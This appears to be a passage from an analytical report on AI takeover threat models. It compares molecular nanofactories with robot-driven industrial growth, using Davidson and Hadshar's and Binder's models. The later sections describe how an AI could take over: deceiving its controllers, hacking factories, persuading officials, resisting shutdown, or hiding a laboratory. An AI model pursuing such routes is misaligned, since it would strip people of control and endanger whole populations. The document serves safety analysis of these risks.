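Titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Like Hall, titotal expected laboratory work to limit how much AI could help. An AI might use a robotic laboratory, but it would have to build that laboratory without nanotechnology. Titotal thought people would have a very good chance of noticing and stopping such a project.

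Several readers replied that this answered a different question. Titotal had looked only at the next decade or so and assumed no sudden leap in AI ability, while Yudkowsky's scenario starts from an AI far beyond human level. Such an AI might also be able to wait for years, so a simulation that takes weeks would be no great obstacle, although a rival AI might act first. Another reader pointed out that people in 1600 would have called flying machines impossible. Titotal answered that anyone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a century away would have been right.

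Some readers said that refuting the nanotechnology example would prove very little, because it only illustrates what a superintelligence could do, and designed organisms or something nobody has imagined might work just as well. Others answered that Yudkowsky had presumably chosen a strong example, so its failure should make people at least a little less worried.

Ruling out nanotechnology should lower the estimated chance that an AI could gain power, by an amount that depends on the other routes. Suppose the nanotechnology route has a 60% chance of working and all other routes together have an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one works is 68%, and it falls to 20% if nanotechnology turns out to be impossible. If the other routes have a 90% chance, the total falls only from 96% to 90%. In either case, ruling out nanotechnology can't show that an AI would be harmless.

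CBN's 2026 results have made part of the critique out of date. Titotal wrote that placing even one carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard, and CBN's tool now does it 93% of the time. The tool works on silicon, which titotal had suggested might have been a more useful material to study. But the result doesn't vindicate the diamond tool, whose energy disadvantage was more than ten times as large as the one CBN calculated for its own tool. It also has little bearing on Yudkowsky's route, which starts with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid. To use CBN's method, an AI would have to buy or take over a specialised low-temperature laboratory, which would be harder to hide than an order for proteins.

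### The route through ordinary robots

*One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* examines Yudkowsky's claim that an AI could do without human industry. An AI runs on chips and electricity, and it currently needs people to supply both. Robots could eventually take over that work.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), writing for Forethought, describe how this might lead to an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical production grows rapidly. They expect this would happen in three stages.

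AI would first direct human workers. Besides the threefold gain from better-run organisations, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could double their productivity, and that the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to about tenfold. In its summary of the work, Forethought expects this increase within a few years.

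A tenfold gain from better management looks much too high for heavy industry. American mines already run at about 85% of capacity and utilities at about 73%, so getting ten times as much metal or electricity would require building new mines and power plants. In Binder's model of the transition, which assumes that robots can do everything from the start, energy output takes nearly five years to grow eightfold even if nothing delays construction.

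In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and start building more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturers use about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they add in a year, so they would take about two years to reproduce those assets. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human brainwork lowers it to about one year.

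Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on past industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in number, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three nine months. After 12 doublings, or about five years and eight months, there would be 4,096 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take about three weeks. This calculation ignores shortages of materials and energy, and it extrapolates from ordinary industries far beyond the growth they have experienced.

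Nanotechnology is the third stage, with doubling times that might eventually fall to days or weeks. By then, an AI in charge of the robot factories would already control an enormous industrial base, so it wouldn't need nanotechnology to become powerful. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might instead develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before any industrial explosion, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's scenario.

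### How Binder gets a doubling time of about a year

Binder arrives at a similar rate from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy has one industry, in which machines make everything, including more machines. Producing $1 of output a year takes 50 cents' worth of installed machines. Of that output, 50 cents' worth is used up as materials and energy, and 10 cents' worth replaces worn-out equipment. The remaining 40 cents' worth can be added to the original 50 cents' worth of machines, so the stock grows at 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months.

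With many industries, the equation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*,

where *x* lists the output of each industry and *g* is the growth rate. *A* records the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace, and *K* the equipment it needs. One particular mix of industries allows them all to grow together at the highest possible rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out that mix and rate for 398 American industries, using data from 2017. Machinery's share of output would be 16 times as large as it is now, and that of basic metals 11 times.

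Besides full automation, the model assumes that a robot costs about $30,000 and that production methods stay the same, and it leaves out foreign trade. The table shows how the result changes as Binder adds more costs. "Emergency" means that factories are staffed around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for normal maintenance.

| Costs included | Emergency: growth per year (doubling time) | No stops at all: growth per year (doubling time) |
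|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computers added | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels added | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Delays in construction and delivery added | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

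These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *g*. At 1.20 per year the economy would grow 3.3-fold in a year. The seven-month doubling time applies only to factories that never stop, before Binder allows for delays. Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the two columns, with a doubling time of 9 to 14 months, which the headline rounds to "roughly every year". That estimate still assumes that people consume almost none of the output.

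Today's economy couldn't grow that fast immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and roughly half as long to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

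An AI, or a company using one, could build a vast industry starting with a small share of the economy, provided that nobody interfered for a decade. If investors put 13% of American output into a separate robot economy, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, or around $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less little more than doubles the wait, because the time depends on the logarithm of the investment.

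### Chips, construction and regulation

Chips are the most plausible bottleneck. If a chip factory takes three years to build, an economy growing at 0.59 per year will need almost six times as many chips by the time it opens. Binder, who posts as djbinder, suggests building more factories at once, but that would work only if builders planned for that demand years ahead. Binder also accepts that growth might slow a great deal if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as the model assumes. In the series' own emergency case, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, though Binder writes that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly.

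Slow construction is less of a problem. Even with an average delay of two years before new buildings became useful, the doubling time in the emergency case would be about 17 months, not counting the extra mining and energy needed. A factory's effective delay is about half its construction time, because builders use the materials gradually.

Robots would not have to do everything, either. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that people cooperate, but an AI that had turned against them would still need them for that one task. If the task were part of chip-making, the AI could not replace its computers as they wore out without people's help.

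Governments can always find a use for more weapons, although Binder's critics are right that people can't use a new car every other day. A country could also keep adding factories while it armed itself. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), three-quarters of the automated factories copy themselves and the rest make other goods. If the number of factories would double in two years with all of them copying themselves, it would still double about every two and a half years with this split.

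In theory, regulation could stop growth altogether. Binder doubts that it would, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that regulation would fail if even a few countries refused to take part. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, discusses why competition makes restraint unstable. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years.

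The argument is strongest once many countries can make their own robots and chips. Before then, a few governments might be able to slow things down. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so controls on those machines could delay a country that wanted to go ahead alone. Binder is probably right that such controls wouldn't last forever, but a delay of several years would be useful to anyone trying to make AI safer.

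### Comparing the two routes

| | Molecular manufacturing | Ordinary robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time before rapid growth | Unknown, and limited by laboratory work | About four years for energy output to double after full automation |
| Doubling time afterwards | Possibly hours or days, until power runs short | About a year at first, perhaps weeks much later |
| Visibility | A laboratory is easy to hide, but an arsenal's power supply isn't | New mines, factories and power stations are visible from the start |
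| Dependence on people | Possibly very low after the first nanofactory | High at first, then falling as robots take over |
| Unproven science | Accurate chemistry, fast machinery and self-copying | Reliable, dexterous robots under AI control |

The robots also need some technology that doesn't exist yet. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are far from being able to run a steelworks. Binder argues that the mechanical parts are already good enough and that better AI would provide the missing control. This is believable, because remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and now perform surgery. Such robots would require much less new science than a nanofactory.

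Whether molecular manufacturing would give an AI a decisive advantage depends largely on how long the laboratory work takes. If an AI could develop a nanofactory within two years, daily doubling might give it more industrial capacity than all the robots built by then. If development took 15 years, robots might have multiplied the economy many times over before the first nanofactory worked. In that case, nanofactories would add to the power of whoever already controlled the robots, unless a weaker group developed them first.

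### If molecular manufacturing is impossible

AI-directed weapons production would still be dangerous. Binder expects a fully automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, with no workers in its arms industry and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with enough robots could become stronger than a populous country without them. Annual doubling is about as fast as American aircraft production grew in the Second World War, but in an automated economy all of industry would be growing, and a shortage of workers would not stop it.

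Rivals would have much more time to react if production doubled every year instead of every day. A country would then need a two-year lead, rather than a two-day lead, to have four times its rival's production. The rival could spend those two years building its own factories, forming alliances or threatening sabotage.

Governments could use satellites to see a robot build-up and count the new power stations, but this wouldn't show them what the AI in control intended to do. People would have ordinary reasons to build robots, such as cheaper houses and better medical care, so an AI with hostile aims could help them and wait. The factories wouldn't look suspicious until the AI stopped obeying orders. The slower route gives people more time to find out whether an AI is trustworthy, but they would have to test the AI as well as watch the factories.

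An AI might also gain power without building much. It could break into the computers that run existing factories, or persuade officials to give it control of weapons a country already has. Binder notes that AI was good enough at hacking in 2026 for the US government to put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Ruling out nanofactories would not reduce these risks.

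### Misuse by people and takeover by AI

The calculations so far have hardly depended on who or what gives the orders. A robot factory makes as many drones for a general as for an AI that has escaped human control, but the two dangers need different safeguards.

In human misuse, the danger comes from the people who control the AI, which does what they want. A leader might use it to design weapons, run the factories and command a robot army against other countries or the leader's own citizens. A more obedient AI makes this danger worse. Binder compares such a leader to rulers who can ignore their people because they live on oil revenue rather than taxes. The most useful protections would be to divide control among several people and institutions, so that no one person could turn the whole system to violence, and to train the AI to refuse plainly illegal orders.

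In an AI takeover, the system acts against the people who are supposed to control it. To keep them from stopping it, the AI would have to deceive them, overpower them or make itself too useful to switch off. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, and that faster industrial growth could therefore bring a takeover sooner. An AI's obedience to people protects against this kind of takeover. People would need reliable ways to detect deception and shut the system down, and would be safer if it still depended on them for some essential work.

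These safeguards can conflict. An AI that refuses a dictator's orders has to judge which orders to refuse, and a badly trained one might refuse to be switched off. Giving one office complete control of the AI would make refusal less likely, but would also give that office the power a dictator wants. Requiring several independent people to approve the use of weapons helps against both dangers, as long as they have time to make a real decision.

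Some governments may be better placed than others to misuse an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to build human-level AI. Such states might find it easier to override local objections to new factories and to hold down consumption, which would leave more output to invest. In Binder's model, with half-year construction delays, a country that invested half its output would quadruple its energy production in 6.6 years, compared with 8.5 years for one that invested 30%. That lead of nearly two years is valuable, but a country that began automating two years earlier could cancel it.

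A government could take the robot route openly, since it already controls land, power stations and police, and can keep inspectors out. An AI acting against its controllers would start with none of these. Molecular manufacturing would be more useful to the AI than to the government, because a small laboratory would be easier to hide than a national building programme. It would also be the harder option, since the AI would have to get years of difficult chemistry right while hiding its purpose from the people running the equipment.
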